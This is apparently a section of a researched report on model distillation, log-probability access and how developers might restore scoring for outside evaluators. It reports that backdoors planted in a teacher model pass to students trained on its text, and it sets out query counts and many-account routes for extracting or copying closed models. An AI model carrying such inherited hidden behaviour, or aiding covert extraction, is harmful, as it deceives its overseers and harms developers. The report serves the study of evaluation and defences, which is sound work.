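In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, so no knowledge of the teacher's design is needed. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, a sampled text shows only the token that was drawn. The student needs many similar examples to learn the split, whereas the probabilities show it at once. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by an AI company, points out that training on sampled text and training on probabilities have the same objective, so the probabilities mainly make the learning more efficient.

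Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much of a teacher's skill a student gained from different kinds of output. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then used it to teach copies of the original model, and repeated most of the experiment with programming problems. The table shows the share of the teacher's improvement that the students gained:

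| What the student learned from | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the most likely tokens | 12% | 46% |
| Probabilities of all tokens | 56% | 44% |
| The teacher's written answers | 96% | 100% |
| Written answers and probabilities | 103% | Not tested |

The students in the first two rows never saw the teacher's worked solutions or its probabilities for the tokens in them, so those rows don't show that probabilities are less useful than text in general. The last two rows are the most relevant comparison, because a copier using a commercial API would have the text anyway. Adding probabilities to the text raised the student's accuracy in mathematics from 43.0% to 45.7%. Some of that small gain may have come from extra training text, which only the combined method used. The teacher and student also started as the same model, which would not be true of a rival copying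 Claude or GPT-6.

Closely matching a teacher's probabilities doesn't guarantee that a student learns the teacher's skills. In another test, Nie and colleagues trained a student on all the teacher's probabilities for ordinary Wikipedia text. The training removed 97% of the measured difference between the two models' probability distributions, but the student gained only 15% of the teacher's improvement in mathematics.

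Probabilities made more difference in *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), which studied how students inherit a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in the teacher. Training on text alone passed on the backdoor, but the effect was 77% as strong as with probabilities in one setting and 49% as strong in another.

Prompt scoring gives the largest advantage. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives the probability of each token in it, which shows where the answer went wrong. Thinking Machines used this method to raise a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 60% to 70%. It took about 77,000 prompts, compared with an estimated 2 million when training on the teacher's text. It also used 9 to 30 times less computation, depending on whether the teacher's answers already existed. The text-only figure is an extrapolation, so the true reduction could be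 larger or smaller.

This is the best technical argument for withholding probabilities from the public, because prompt scoring is also what evaluators most need. Copying a closed model this way would still be harder than in that experiment, where the teacher and student came from the same family. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that token-by-token distillation normally requires a shared tokeniser, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's. Text-only methods are also improving. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a student can learn from its own answers without the teacher's probabilities.

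Copying a model at large scale doesn't depend on log-probabilities. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Claude's API has never returned log-probabilities, so the companies must have relied on text. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which gave it a training signal without token probabilities.

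### What the companies have said

The companies' public statements are about copying in general and about hidden reasoning. In January 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to distill leading US models, and that OpenAI took countermeasures. According to The News, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation. It also said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had routed their traffic through third parties to disguise it.

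The same month, Google said it had disrupted attempts by researchers and private companies around the world to copy Gemini's abilities. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Hiding a model's reasoning gives only partial protection, since *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from several closed models.

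None of these statements gives copying as a reason for removing log-probabilities, and the forum reply to J_Kvt about Gemini gave no reason. Developers could also have removed the feature because of the cost of supporting it, or because a reasoning model's final log-probabilities have limited meaning. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons mattered, so they don't know which safeguards would persuade a developer to restore access.

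### What each remedy would restore and expose

Five measures would restore different parts of what evaluators have lost:

| Measure | What evaluators would regain | Main risk or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt scoring for registered benchmarks | Likelihood, perplexity, minimal pairs and the ordering test for leaked questions | The developer sees the test in advance |
| Rounded or rate-limited probabilities | Most of these tests, and confidence scores | Attackers can use many accounts |
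| Developers run outsiders' scoring code | Any score the developer agrees to compute | Outsiders must trust the result |
| Vetted researcher access | Potentially everything, including tests designed along the way | Few people could repeat the work |
| Keeping old versions available | The ability to repeat and correct earlier studies | The developer pays to keep old models running |

With **registered benchmarks**, an evaluator would submit a fixed set of texts, and the API would score only those. This would give almost no help to either kind of attacker. To find that a model's width is 4,096, an attacker needs the probabilities of more than 4,096 different tokens after the same text, but a multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers. On-policy distillation needs scores for answers the student has just written, which a fixed benchmark can't contain.

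Registration works best for public benchmarks. Registering a private test would show it to the developer, who could then train on it, although the developer can already see any questions that evaluators send through its API. An evaluator who wants to follow up a surprising result with new sentences would also have to register those sentences and wait.

Rounding each log-probability to two decimal places would change the average NLL per token by at most 0.005, and therefore the perplexity by at most about 0.5%, which is precise enough for most comparisons. But every probability above about 0.995 would become 1, which would create ties between a very confident model's answers, and small changes to a model would be harder to detect. It is less clear how much protection rounding would give. Carlini and colleagues say that enough noise would stop their attack, but they did only preliminary experiments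 and warn that the noise could make the outputs less useful.

A rate limit could allow evaluations while slowing attacks and distillation, which need many more requests. Scoring four answers to each of 1,000 questions takes 4,000 requests. The 2024 attack needed up to 40 million queries to find GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, and the on-policy distillation experiment scored about 300,000 answers. With a limit of 10,000 requests a day, an evaluator could finish the benchmark in a day, while the distillation would take about a month and the attack up to 11 years.

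However, someone with 24,000 accounts could send 40 million queries in about four hours. Rate limits therefore work only if the developer checks who is behind each account. Carlini and colleagues add that enforcing a shared limit could mean keeping a record of all users' queries, which raises privacy concerns.

Evaluators would also be unable to run some safety tests if providers restored only a short list of log-probabilities. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tracks the probabilities of words associated with refusing or complying while a model writes its reply. Only about 2% to 3% of the refusal words appeared among the top 20 tokens, so the test requires probabilities for tokens the evaluator chooses. Nie and colleagues found that tokens outside the top 20 held an average of 17.6% of the probability in their small mathematics model. An evaluator who saw only the top 20 would know that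 total but not how the model divided it among the other tokens.

**Running outsiders' code.** An evaluator could send a scoring program to the developer, which would run it and return only the results. For the ordering test, the developer would return one total for each arrangement of the questions, with no probabilities for individual tokens. This would reveal much less than prompt scoring, but the evaluator couldn't be sure that the developer had used the advertised model or run the program unchanged.

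Evaluators could partly check the probabilities a developer reports by sampling through the public API. If the developer reports that the model gives a one-token answer with a probability of 0.5, about 40 to 60 of 100 samples should contain it, provided the sampling settings match. This wouldn't work for long texts or very unlikely answers, for which evaluators most need the developer's figures.

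The research interfaces that Bucknall and Trager proposed would let vetted researchers design new tests as they work, which a list of registered benchmarks doesn't allow. The developer could forbid training on the outputs by contract and watch for unusual numbers of requests.

Anthropic's experience shows why developers may hesitate to give evaluators more access. It says educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups were the most common routes to fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened verification for all three. A university email address is therefore not enough to verify an applicant, but strict checks could exclude students and researchers at lesser-known institutions. Developers might also turn away their critics, unless someone else decides who qualifies.

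Evaluators need continued access to old model versions as well as access to probabilities, as the GPT-4 forecasts show. With access to probabilities, Gruver and colleagues could have tuned GPT-4 as they tuned GPT-3, trying up to 32 settings for each of eight series, and then evaluated the final forecasts, all by scoring fewer than 300 texts. That is a tiny amount of data compared with what an attack needs. But GPT-4 has since been shut down, so adding prompt scoring to OpenAI's current models would not help anyone correct the original comparison.

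A developer could take an old model off the public API, store its weights, and run it again for a few days once enough evaluators had registered tests for it. This would cost less than running it continuously, and would let outsiders check whether a surprising result came from the model or from the original test.

### Special access in practice

Regulation already gives some outside evaluators a basis for asking for more access than the public gets. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of models that pose systemic risks should give independent evaluators adequate free access to the most capable released version, its chains of thought (written reasoning), and the version with the fewest safeguards. The list doesn't include token probabilities. An evaluator could argue that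 access is inadequate without them for a particular test, but the developer could reasonably disagree.

A few evaluators have already had more than ordinary API access. Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. No outsider could have made that assessment from API outputs, even with log-probabilities.

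Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their work. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the conclusion. Log-probabilities should be easier to share, because an evaluator can publish a benchmark's total likelihood without revealing the probabilities behind it. An access agreement could specify in advance which totals the evaluator may publish, so the developer can't withhold a result after seeing it.
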